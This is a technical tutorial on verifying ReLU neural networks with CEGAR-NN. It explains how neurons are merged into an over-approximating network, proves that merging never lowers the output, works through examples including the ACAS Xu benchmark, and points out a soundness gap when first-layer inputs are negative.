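# Verifying ReLU networks by merging neurons and refining on counterexamples

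## What does it mean to verify a network, and why make it smaller first?

Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, aims to prove mathematically that a statement holds for every input a trained network could receive, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that engineers had tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. When a neural network takes over the system's decisions, its inputs are continuous, so no number of simulated encounters can rule out a fault between the tested points.

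Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation, and in the worst case the amount grows exponentially with the number of neurons. One way to reduce it is to prove the statement about a smaller network, built so that the proof also holds for the original. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build the smaller network by merging neurons, and they undo some of the merges if it is too imprecise for the proof. Their tool is called CEGAR-NN.

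### Networks and queries

A feedforward network passes numbers through an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network that function is $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is active on a given input if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. The output layer computes weighted sums without applying ReLU.

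Elboher and colleagues give a tiny example with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output $y$. The weights into the hidden neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are 1 and 2, so

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

An input of 3 gives hidden values 3 and 0 and an output of 3. An input of −3 gives hidden values 0 and 3 and an output of 6.

A verification query $\langle N, P, Q \rangle$ consists of a network $N$, a condition $P$ on the input and a condition $Q$ on the output. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if some input $x$ satisfies $P$ while $N(x)$ satisfies $Q$, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) otherwise. By convention, $Q$ describes unwanted behaviour, i.e. the negation of the property to be proved. If the query is SAT, the property fails and $x$ is a counterexample. If it is UNSAT, the property holds.

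For the tiny network, let $Q$ be $y > 1.5$. If $P$ is $0 \le x \le 1$, the query is UNSAT, because on that range the output equals the input and never exceeds 1. Widening $P$ to $-1 \le x \le 1$ makes the query SAT, since $x = -1$ gives $y = 2$.

### From several outputs to one

Elboher and colleagues restrict $P$ to a conjunction of linear constraints on the inputs and $Q$ to the form $y > c$, where $y$ is the network's only output and $c$ is a constant. Most real networks have several outputs, and most interesting properties compare them, but a few extra neurons can compute the comparison within the network, so the restriction rules out little.

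Suppose a network has outputs $y_1, y_2, y_3$, and the unwanted behaviour is "$y_2 > y_1$ or $y_2 > y_3$". We can add one ReLU neuron for each comparison. The first receives the difference $y_2 - y_1$, and we call its value $t_1$. The second receives $y_2 - y_3$, and its value is $t_2$. Their sum, $z$, becomes the network's new output. The value $t_1$ is positive when $y_2 > y_1$ and zero otherwise, and $t_2$ does the same for $y_2 > y_3$. Since neither can be negative, $z > 0$ exactly when at least one of the two comparisons holds. For example, outputs (4, 5, 9) give $t_1 = 1$, $t_2 = 0$ and $z = 1$, so the unwanted behaviour has occurred. For an "and", we replace the sum with the smaller of the two values, which a few neurons can compute using $\min(a, b) = a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$.

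Because each network outputs a single number, we can say that one network's output is larger than another's, which matters later.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Most of the experiments on merging neurons use the ACAS Xu networks. ACAS Xu was originally a lookup table of more than 2GB that mapped sensor readings to steering advice. Because of concerns about fitting the table into certified avionics hardware, its developers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3MB. Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the time until loss of vertical separation and the previous advisory, select which network to run. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

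Each network has 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all, and 5 outputs. The outputs score five advisories: clear-of-conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, not the highest.

Some of the properties come from experts on the system. One states that if the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft, the score for clear-of-conflict stays below a fixed threshold. Its negation, "the score exceeds the threshold", already has the form $y > c$. Another states that, for a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network will choose either clear-of-conflict or "weak left" again. Katz and colleagues found this one to be SAT, with a counterexample on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy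 also seen in simulations.

Robustness queries need no such expertise. They check whether a small change to the input can change the advice. Katz and colleagues call a network $\delta$-locally robust at a point $x_0$ if it gives the same advisory for every $x$ that differs from $x_0$ by at most $\delta$ in each coordinate. The property fails if some other advisory scores lower than the original winner $y_i$ somewhere in that box. This negation is a chain of "or"s like the example above, with four comparisons instead of two.

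Elboher and colleagues pose a narrower question. They pick a point $x_0$ where the winner $y_i$ scores far below the runner-up $y_j$, and ask whether some $x$ satisfies

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad y_j \le y_i,$$

with $\delta = 0.1$. Apart from exact ties, this is the single-output query $y_i - y_j > 0$. An UNSAT answer proves that the runner-up cannot overtake the winner within the box. It does not cover the three remaining advisories, so it is weaker than full local robustness, though each of those could have a query of its own.

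The size of the box strongly affects how long verification takes. At one of the five points that Katz and colleagues tested, proving robustness took 6 seconds for $\delta = 0.01$, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. In a wider box, more neurons can be either active or inactive.

### Why the cost grows with size

As Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, a network is a set of linear equations apart from its activation functions. Standard linear programming handles those equations well, but the ReLUs are an obstacle. Each ReLU is linear both when active and when inactive, but which case applies is not known in advance. A solver can do a case split, which means searching one branch where the neuron is assumed active and another where it is assumed inactive. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the whole query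 is a linear program.

The tiny network has two ReLUs, so there are four cases to check when looking for an input with $-1 \le x \le 1$ that gives $y > 1.5$. If the first neuron is active and the second inactive, then $x \ge 0$ and $y = x$, which cannot exceed 1. If both are active or both inactive, $x$ and $y$ must be 0. If the first is inactive and the second active, then $x \le 0$ and $y = -2x$, so any allowed $x$ below −0.75 is a counterexample.

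A network with $n$ ReLUs can have $2^n$ cases, which is about $10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network. No known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding true/false values that make every clause of a logical formula true, into a network and a query. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

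Membership in NP requires a short certificate for every SAT answer. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself, but a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that these numbers always have a short description. Sälzer and Lange repair the proof by using the list of active and inactive ReLUs instead, which takes one bit per neuron. A linear program then finds the input. It follows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs the network has. The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and a single output. So a method that aims to make queries easier has good reason to reduce the number of ReLUs.

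In typical cases, solvers do much better than the worst case of $2^n$, mainly because of bound propagation. The solver starts from the limits on the inputs and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. In the tiny network with $0 \le x \le 1$, the sum entering the second neuron lies between −1 and 0, so that neuron is always inactive and needs no split. Each split also tightens the limits on other neurons, which may settle some of them. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the rest.

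Even so, verification is slow. The solver took 394,517 seconds (about four and a half days) and 1.5 million case splits to check the clear-of-conflict threshold property on 41 networks, and it timed out on the other 4. In a separate comparison on eight easier queries, the commercial solver Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. According to its logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could avoid case splits and ran out of time whenever it could not.

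Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, tries to postpone the splits. It extends the simplex method for linear programs and represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the weighted sum that enters it and one for the value that leaves it. At first it lets these two disagree. Starting from an assignment that satisfies the linear equations, it repeatedly picks a variable outside its limits, or a pair that violates the ReLU rule, and corrects it, which may upset other variables that it must then correct. It splits on a neuron only after repairing that neuron's pair five times. The answer is SAT if every variable is within its limits and every pair obeys the ReLU rule, and UNSAT if every branch reaches a variable that no adjustment can bring within its limits. The implementation uses floating-point arithmetic and checks the accumulated rounding error, so an UNSAT answer is strong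 evidence but not quite a proof. Marabou, the later solver that CEGAR-NN uses, also branches on whether a ReLU is active.

### Checking a simpler model first

The idea of verifying a simplified stand-in predates neural network verification and comes from model checking, in which a program explores all the states that a finite system, such as a circuit, can reach. The number of states multiplies with every variable added, so large industrial designs quickly become unmanageable. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) proposed an automatic way around this, building on earlier work by Kurshan and others. The procedure groups states to form an abstract model, which keeps every behaviour of the real system and may add others. It then checks the abstract model. If the property holds there, it also holds for the real system. If it fails, the procedure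 tests whether the real system can produce the counterexample. If so, it has found a fault. If not, it splits one of the groups to remove that counterexample and checks again.

Their example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, and the property to prove is that it always returns to red. If green and yellow are merged into one state, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The simplified light can then stay on "go" forever, which the real light cannot do. A counterexample like this, which exists only in the simplified model, is called spurious.

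Clarke and colleagues' larger test used a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which two versions of the model checker SMV had been unable to handle. With the new method, the checker simplified 144 of the design's variables, needed three rounds of refinement, and found a subtle error. They also proved that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so they used a fast heuristic to decide how to split.

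For neural networks the counterpart of "keeps every behaviour" is an inequality. Let $\bar N$ be the smaller, abstract network, and build it so that

$$N(x) \le \bar N(x) \quad \text{for every allowed input } x.$$

Such an $\bar N$ is an over-approximation of $N$. Suppose the solver returns UNSAT for $\langle \bar N, P, Q \rangle$, where $Q$ is $y > c$. Then $\bar N(x) \le c$ for every $x$ that satisfies $P$. Since $N(x) \le \bar N(x)$, this proves the property for $N$ without running the solver on $N$.

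A SAT answer for the abstract network $\bar N$ does not carry over to the original network $N$. It supplies an input $x_0$ with $\bar N(x_0) > c$, but $N(x_0)$ may or may not exceed $c$. Elboher and colleagues give an example in which the original network returns 3 and the abstract one returns 5. This gap may do no harm when proving that the output never exceeds 10, but when the bound is 4, the solver may return this input as a counterexample even though the original network satisfies the bound there. Running $N$ once on $x_0$ shows whether the counterexample is real. If $N(x_0) > c$, it is real and the search ends. Otherwise, the abstract network needs refinement.

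The argument depends on $Q$ having the form $y > c$. Raising the output can only make this easier to satisfy, so an over-approximation may produce false alarms but cannot hide a violation. If $Q$ were $1 < y < 2$, a larger output could move a real violation out of the forbidden range, so UNSAT for the over-approximation would no longer imply UNSAT for the original network.

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied abstraction and refinement to neural networks in 2010, well before the ReLU solvers described above. Their networks used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, and they over-approximated its curve with rectangles so that an existing solver, HySAT, could handle it. According to *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog post about their paper, the case study was a network with three hidden neurons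 that predicted the position of a robot arm. They refined the approximation when they found a spurious counterexample but didn't use the counterexample to decide where to refine, so they called the method "counterexample-triggered" and not "counterexample-guided". Elboher and colleagues wrote that it could handle networks of up to a few dozen neurons.

That limit is not surprising, because Pulina and Tacchella simplified the function inside each neuron but kept the same number of neurons. CEGAR-NN instead keeps the ReLU exact and reduces the number of neurons, merging them only when doing so cannot lower the output.

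## How can neurons be merged without the output ever falling?

CEGAR-NN needs a smaller network whose output is at least as high as the original's on every allowed input. Elboher and colleagues achieve this by making each merged neuron err in one direction only. The merged neuron must be at least as large as each neuron it replaces if raising those neurons raises the network's output, and at most as large if raising them lowers the output. Averaging two neurons would not work, because the average is too high for one and too low for the other.

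Many hidden neurons have no fixed direction, meaning that raising their value can raise the output on some inputs and lower it on others. This can happen when a neuron feeds one neuron that pushes the output up and another that pushes it down. Elboher and colleagues therefore begin by splitting neurons into copies that each have a fixed direction.

### Splitting neurons into four classes

Let $w(p, v)$ be the weight on the edge from neuron $p$ to neuron $v$ in the next layer. The preprocessing makes two passes over the hidden neurons.

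In the first pass, it replaces each hidden neuron $v$ with two copies, $v^+$ and $v^-$. Both copies keep all of $v$'s incoming edges and its bias, so both have the same value as $v$ on every input. They share out the outgoing edges by sign. For every neuron $q$ in the next layer,

$$w'(v^+, q) = \max(w(v,q), 0), \qquad w'(v^-, q) = \min(w(v,q), 0).$$

A weight of 0 is the same as no edge. The two new weights add up to the old one, so $q$ receives the same total as before and the network's output does not change. The copy $v^+$ is a pos neuron, meaning its nonzero outgoing weights are all positive, and $v^-$ is a neg neuron, meaning its nonzero outgoing weights are all negative.

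The second pass sorts neurons by their effect on the output. If the network is cut at a hidden layer, that layer's values become the inputs to the rest of the network. With the other neurons in the layer held fixed, a neuron is inc if increasing its value increases the output, and dec if decreasing its value increases the output. Elboher and colleagues define both with a strict inequality, which a ReLU network cannot always satisfy, because a small increase changes nothing if every neuron in the next layer is inactive. The method only needs the weaker condition that raising an inc neuron or lowering a dec neuron never lowers the output.

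This pass starts at the output $y$, which is inc, and works backwards one layer at a time. Suppose the neurons in the next layer already have their inc and dec labels. The procedure replaces each pos neuron $v^+$ with two copies, which again keep all the incoming edges, and gives them these outgoing weights:

$$w''(v^{+,I}, q) = \begin{cases} w'(v^+, q) & \text{if } q \text{ is inc} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad w''(v^{+,D}, q) = \begin{cases} w'(v^+, q) & \text{if } q \text{ is dec} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

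The copy $v^{+,I}$ has positive edges to inc neurons only. Raising it raises them, which never lowers the output, so it is inc. Lowering $v^{+,D}$ lowers the dec neurons it feeds, so it is dec. For a neg neuron, the copy that feeds dec neurons is inc, because raising it lowers them, and the copy that feeds inc neurons is dec.

| Class | Outgoing weights | Feeds only |
|---|---|---|
| pos, inc | positive | inc neurons |
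| pos, dec | positive | dec neurons |
| neg, inc | negative | dec neurons |
| neg, dec | negative | inc neurons |

In the table, every positive edge out of a hidden neuron joins two neurons with the same label, inc or dec, and every negative edge joins neurons with opposite labels.

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a neuron with three outgoing edges: one of weight 2 to an inc neuron, one of weight 4 to a dec neuron, and one of weight −1 to another inc neuron. The first pass gives the edges of weight 2 and 4 to the pos copy and the edge of weight −1 to the neg copy. The second pass splits the pos copy into an inc neuron with the edge of weight 2 and a dec neuron with the edge of weight 4. The neg copy has only a negative edge to an inc neuron, so it is dec and needs no further split. The three resulting neurons all have the original neuron's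 value $v$, so the next layer still receives $2v$, $4v$ and $-v$.

The new network gives the same outputs as the original and has at most four times as many hidden neurons, because each of the two passes at most doubles their number. For ACAS Xu, 300 hidden neurons become up to 1,200. The last hidden layer doesn't have to grow, because each neuron there has only one outgoing edge, to $y$, and that edge already determines its class.

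The copying first makes the network larger, so the method helps only if merging then removes more neurons than the copying added. This is possible because merging to saturation, i.e. until no two neurons of the same class remain in any hidden layer, leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer, or at most 24 in a network with six hidden layers.

### The merge rule

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same hidden layer and belong to the same class. Call them $v_1$ and $v_2$, with biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, and let $t$ be the neuron that replaces them. For each neuron $p$ in the layer before and each neuron $q$ in the layer after, the new weights for a pair of inc neurons are

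$$\bar w(p, t) = \max\{w(p, v_1),\, w(p, v_2)\}, \qquad \bar w(t, q) = w(v_1, q) + w(v_2, q),$$

and the new bias is $\bar b = \max\{b_1, b_2\}$. For a pair of dec neurons, both maxima become minima. The outgoing weights are sums in every class.

Elboher and colleagues set all biases to zero to keep the notation short, while Liu and colleagues state the bias rule. The two versions agree because a bias is equivalent to the weight on an edge from an extra neuron whose value is always 1.

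To see why dec neurons need the minimum, consider

$$y = -\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2).$$

Both hidden neurons are dec. At $(1, 1)$ their values are 3 and 4, so $y = -3 - 8 = -11$. Taking minima of the incoming weights gives the merged network $-3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, which outputs −6 there, above the original. Taking maxima would give $-3\,\text{ReLU}(3x_1 + 2x_2)$, which outputs −15, below the original.

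The merged neurons must also belong to the same class, or the output can fall. In $y = \text{ReLU}(2x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$, the first neuron is inc and the second is dec, and the output at $x = 1$ is 1. If we merged them, their outgoing weights, 1 and −1, would add up to 0, so the output would drop to 0 whatever incoming weight we chose.

### Three neurons into one

The following example is adapted from one by Elboher and colleagues. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and three hidden neurons:

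$$y = 5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2) + 4\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2).$$

All three outgoing weights are positive and connect directly to the output, so all three neurons are pos and inc, and any of them can merge. At the input $(1, 0)$, the neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the output is $5 + 12 + 8 = 25$.

Suppose we merge the first neuron with the third. Their incoming weights are $(1, -2)$ and $(2, -3)$, so the merged neuron gets $(2, -2)$, and its outgoing weight is $5 + 4 = 9$. The network becomes

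$$9\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 2x_2) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2),$$

which returns $18 + 12 = 30$ at $(1, 0)$. Merging the remaining two neurons gives $12\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2)$, which returns 48. We would have reached the same single neuron by merging in any other order, because a maximum or a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. (Merges in different layers do interact.)

| Neurons merged | Resulting network | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0.5, 0.5) |
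|---|---|---|---|
| none | original | 25 | 4.5 |
| first and third | $9\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 2x_2) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2)$ | 30 | 4.5 |
| second and third | $5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2) + 7\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2)$ | 33 | 10.5 |
| first and second | $8\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2) + 4\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2)$ | 40 | 12 |
| all three | $12\,\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2)$ | 48 | 18 |

Merging never lowers the output, but the size of the increase varies a lot. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, merging the first and third neurons leaves the output unchanged, and at $(0, 1)$ all five networks return 0.

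All five networks reach their highest output at $(1, 0)$, because they rise with $x_1$ and fall with $x_2$, so their outputs there determine which upper bounds on $y$ they can prove. The single neuron is enough to show that $y$ never exceeds 50, since its maximum is 48. If the bound is 35, the single neuron produces a spurious counterexample, because it returns 48 at $(1, 0)$ while the original returns 25. The networks that merge only the first and third neurons, or only the second and third, still prove this bound. If the bound is 28, none of the four smaller networks can prove it.

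The increase has two causes. First, the merged neuron must carry the outgoing weight of every neuron it replaces. In the single-neuron network, the value 4 at $(1, 0)$ is multiplied by 12 instead of the original 3. Second, the merged neuron may not match any original neuron. The merged weights $(2, -2)$ combine one weight from the first neuron with one from the third. At the input $(1, 0.9)$, those two neurons have weighted sums of −0.8 and −0.7, so both are inactive, but the merged neuron's sum is 0.2, so it is active.

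In deeper networks, the errors from merging pass through further layers. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) gives an example with two hidden layers in which merging two pairs of neurons raises the output from 9 to 16 on one input and from −6 to 6 on another.

### Why the output cannot fall

Elboher and colleagues state as a lemma that a merge never lowers the output, but omit the proof for lack of space. The argument below proves the lemma for two inc neurons $v_1$ and $v_2$. For dec neurons, every inequality about the merged neuron's value is reversed.

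**The merged neuron is at least as large as each neuron it replaces.** Let $u_p$ be the value of neuron $p$ in the layer before. This layer comes before the merge, so its values are the same in both networks. The weighted sum entering the merged neuron $t$ satisfies

$$\sum_p \max\{w(p,v_1), w(p,v_2)\}\, u_p + \max\{b_1, b_2\} \;\ge\; \sum_p w(p,v_1)\, u_p + b_1,$$

and the same holds with $v_2$ and $b_2$ on the right. We can check this term by term. The larger of two weights, multiplied by $u_p$, is at least the product of either weight with $u_p$, provided that $u_p$ is not negative. This is the only place where the proof uses the sign of the entering values. ReLU never decreases as its argument grows, so after applying it we still have $t \ge v_1$ and $t \ge v_2$.

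**The merge amounts to raising both neurons to the value of $t$.** Each neuron $q$ in the next layer receives $(w(v_1,q) + w(v_2,q))\,t = w(v_1,q)\,t + w(v_2,q)\,t$ from the merged neuron. It would receive the same amount from $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the original network if we replaced both their values with $t$ and left the rest of the layer unchanged. The outgoing weights therefore have to be summed, since averaging them would halve the contribution.

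**Raising inc neurons cannot lower the output.** Suppose that in some layer no inc neuron has gone down and no dec neuron has gone up. By the sign rule, an inc neuron in the next layer has only positive edges from inc neurons and only negative edges from dec neurons, so no term in its weighted sum has gone down. A dec neuron has the opposite signs, so none of its terms has gone up. ReLU preserves both directions, so the same is true of the next layer. Repeating this layer by layer brings us to the output $y$, which is inc and so cannot have fallen. This argument relies on the preprocessing and on the network having a single output.

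Since $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both inc, raising them to $t$ cannot lower the output, so $\bar N(x) \ge N(x)$. If one of them were dec, raising it would push the output down while raising the other pushed it up, as in the example $\text{ReLU}(2x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$.

**The argument also applies to further merges**, because the merged network still follows the sign rule. Its new outgoing weights are sums of weights with the same sign. Its new incoming weights, if they come from a hidden neuron, are maxima or minima of weights with the same sign, some of which may be zero. The merged network can therefore be merged again, in the same layer or another one, and the output again cannot fall. Combining the inequalities from any number of merges gives $N(x) \le \bar N(x)$.

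The proof depends on whether a neuron is labeled inc or dec but not on whether it is labeled pos or neg, so Liu and colleagues need only two classes instead of four.

The maximum is also the best choice of incoming weights if we know only that the incoming values are nonnegative. To lie above both weighted sums at $u = 0$, a linear function needs a bias of at least $\max\{b_1, b_2\}$. To stay above them as a single $u_p$ grows very large and the others stay at zero, it needs a weight on $u_p$ at least as large as both original weights. A tighter merge therefore needs more information, such as limits on the neurons' values.

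### What goes wrong with negative inputs

Hidden layers after the first receive ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative, while the first receives the network's inputs, which can be. The consequences below are derived from the merge rule and do not come from the papers.

The smallest failing case has one input and two hidden neurons:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Both neurons are pos and inc, with incoming weights 1 and −1. The merge rule gives the merged neuron an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so the network becomes $2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$. At $x = -1$, the output falls from 1 in the original network to 0 in the merged one.

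This can produce a false proof. Let the input condition be $-1 \le x \le 0$ and the unwanted behaviour $y > 0.5$. The query is SAT for the original network, with $x = -1$ as a counterexample. The merged network returns 0 on the whole range, so the solver reports UNSAT and the method would conclude that the property holds. Refinement doesn't correct this, because it starts only after a SAT answer.

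The three-neuron network has the same problem if its inputs range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. At $(-1, -1)$ its neurons have weighted sums of 1, −3 and 1, so the original returns $5 + 0 + 4 = 9$. The single merged neuron has a weighted sum of $-4 + 1 = -3$ and returns 0.

A shift of the inputs repairs this. Verification queries normally give each input a lower limit, $x_p \ge l_p$. Define $x'_p = x_p - l_p$, which is never negative. To keep the network's output the same, we change the bias of each neuron $v_j$ in the first hidden layer from $b_j$ to

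$$b'_j = b_j + \sum_p w(p, v_j)\, l_p.$$

Then we merge as usual, taking the maximum of the weights and of the new biases. For $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ on $-1 \le x \le 1$, the shifted input is $x' = x + 1$, and the neurons become $\text{ReLU}(x' - 1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x' + 1)$. They merge into $2\,\text{ReLU}(x' + 1) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x + 2)$. At $x = -1$ this gives 2, above the original output of 1.

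We can also leave the inputs alone and put the whole correction into the merged neuron's bias. Translating the shifted merge back gives

$$\bar b = \max_j \Big( b_j + \sum_p w(p, v_j)\, l_p \Big) - \sum_p \bar w(p, t)\, l_p,$$

with a minimum in place of the maximum for dec neurons. If all the lower limits are zero, this is the ordinary rule. If some of them are positive, the bias comes out no larger than under the ordinary rule, and sometimes smaller, so the correction can tighten a merge that was already sound.

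The formula also gives a quick test of whether an ordinary merge was safe. For inc neurons, the merged weights are at least as large as the original ones, so the gap between the merged sum and any original sum is smallest when every input is at its lower limit. If the merged neuron's sum at that corner of the input box is at least as large as the sum of each neuron it replaces, the same is true everywhere in the box. The corrected bias is the smallest one that passes this test.

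The correction makes the merged network a looser bound on the original. On $-1 \le x \le 1$, the merged network $2\,\text{ReLU}(x + 2)$ reaches 6, while the original never exceeds 1. The bound is tighter on a narrower box. On $-1 \le x \le -0.8$, which is as wide as the boxes in the robustness queries with $\delta = 0.1$, the merged network reaches 2.4.

An alternative is to split each input into a positive part, $x^+ = \text{ReLU}(x)$, and a negative part, $x^- = \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Neither is ever negative, and $x = x^+ - x^-$, so the first hidden layer can take the two parts as inputs and its neurons can be merged under the ordinary rule. For $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, this gives $2\,\text{ReLU}(x^+ + x^-) = 2|x|$, which is at most 2 on $[-1, 1]$. Separating the inputs also helps with the three-neuron network on $[-1, 1]^2$, whose highest output is 50. Merging all three neurons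 raises that to 108 with the corrected bias, but only to 84 with separated inputs.

Separating the inputs adds at most two ReLUs per input, or ten for an ACAS Xu network. An input that never changes sign within the box needs none, since we can use $x$ or $-x$ directly, whichever is nonnegative.

The simplest repair is to leave the first hidden layer unmerged. Its neurons then don't need to be split either, because the proof uses the sign rule only from the merged layer onwards. An ACAS Xu network merged to saturation would keep its 50 original neurons in that layer and at most four in each of the other five, for a total of up to 70 hidden neurons instead of 24.

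### How the papers treat the condition

Elboher and colleagues use the non-negativity condition only in the caption to their three-neuron example, where they justify the merge by noting that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are outputs of ReLU neurons and so are non-negative. The lemma that follows covers every input $x$, whatever its sign. In their 2022 paper, they prove two further lemmas about merged neurons, again on the grounds that the entering values are ReLU outputs, but their main theorem allows any input box $l \le x \le u$. Liu and colleagues state their version of the lemma for each input $x$, and *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) also describes the guarantee as holding whenever the two networks receive the same input.

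Taken literally, these statements are too strong, and the network $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ is a counterexample. They are correct for merges from the second hidden layer onwards, and for all merges if the inputs are non-negative.

The gap matters for ACAS Xu, the benchmark both groups use to test their tools. Liu and colleagues note that the networks take normalised sensor data. Normalising subtracts a mean, which makes every below-average value negative, and two of the five inputs are angles that can be negative even before normalisation. Merging to saturation also includes the first hidden layer, which receives these inputs directly.

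Published results may all still be correct. SAT answers are safe because the method runs the original network on each counterexample before accepting it. An UNSAT answer may be correct even if a merge in the first layer was unsound, since other merges raise the output and may more than offset the loss, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Neither group's merge rule, as printed, includes a shift. Whether the proof covers their UNSAT answers depends on whether their released code shifts the inputs, leaves the first hidden layer unmerged, or does neither. The corner test could settle the matter for a particular query without rerunning the solver.

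### Activation functions with negative values

With some other activation functions, such as leaky ReLU, the inequality for the merged sum can fail in any layer. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so its outputs can be negative.

A related difficulty arises in *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020), which studies a different way of merging neurons. Each edge of the smaller network carries a set of possible weights, such as an interval, instead of a single number. The network returns the set of all outputs that weights chosen from these sets can produce. It is sound if, for every input, this set contains the original network's output.

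Sotoudeh and Thakur's counterexample has one input, two hidden neurons that receive $x$ and $-x$, and three outputs: the sum of the two neurons, the first neuron alone and the second neuron alone. With a leaky ReLU that halves negative values, the input $x = 1$ gives hidden values of 1 and −0.5, so the outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. After the merge, a single hidden neuron feeds all three outputs through weights that are never negative, so the outputs can't have opposite signs and no choice of weights reproduces the original result. They prove that a similar failure exists for every activation function that takes both positive and negative values, as long as the sets of weights are at least as precise as intervals.

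The condition for using intervals applies to the values that leave the merged neurons, whereas CEGAR-NN's applies to the values that enter them. Intervals therefore also work with negative inputs. For $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, the merged neuron's incoming weight can be anything from −1 to 1 and its outgoing weight is 2. At $x = -1$, choosing −0.5 gives the correct output, 1. CEGAR-NN must fix one weight in advance, and the maximum is the right one only for non-negative inputs.

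Sotoudeh and Thakur still use a similar repair. They replace $\sigma(x)$ with $\max(\sigma(x) + |C|, 0)$, which is never negative, and undo the shift in the next layer. Here $C$ is a lower limit on the activation function's outputs over the input region. The change takes at most one extra neuron per layer and leaves the network's output unchanged on that region. The limit does not have to be tight, so $C = -1$ always works for the hyperbolic tangent, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The same shift would make the entering values non-negative for the max and min rule, but the rest of the proof would still need an activation function that never decreases.

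## What happens when the smaller network gives a spurious counterexample?

The single-neuron version of the three-neuron network violates the claim that $y$ never exceeds 35, because it returns 48 at $(1, 0)$. The three-neuron network satisfies the claim at that point, so the counterexample is spurious. CEGAR-NN then undoes some of the merges and runs the solver again.

### The loop

To decide a query $\langle N, P, Q \rangle$, where $Q$ is $y > c$, Elboher and colleagues use the following procedure:

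1. Preprocess $N$ so that every hidden neuron belongs to one of the four classes, then merge neurons to get an abstract network $\bar N$.
2. Run the solver on $\langle \bar N, P, Q \rangle$. If the answer is UNSAT, return UNSAT.
3. If the answer is SAT, take the solver's counterexample $x_0$ and compute $N(x_0)$. If $N(x_0) > c$, return SAT together with $x_0$.
4. Otherwise $x_0$ is spurious. Undo a merge in $\bar N$ and go back to step 2.

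**Soundness.** If a query is UNSAT for an over-approximation of $N$, it is also UNSAT for $N$, and step 3 tests every counterexample on $N$ itself. The answer is therefore correct as long as $\bar N$ is an over-approximation in every round. For merges in the first hidden layer, this depends on the sign of the inputs.

The loop terminates because all the merging happens in step 1 and each pass through step 4 adds at least one neuron to $\bar N$. After finitely many passes no merges are left, so $\bar N$ computes the same function as $N$ and can't produce a spurious counterexample. For an ACAS Xu network merged to saturation, undoing one merge at a time takes at most 1,200 − 24 = 1,176 passes.

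That bound is a poor guide to the running time, because every pass is a new verification query that the solver starts from scratch. The last possible query is also harder than necessary, because it is on the preprocessed network, which can have four times as many hidden neurons as the original. A tool could query the original instead. Elboher and colleagues (2022) warn that poor choices of which neurons to merge and which merges to undo can make the sequence slower than one query on the original network.

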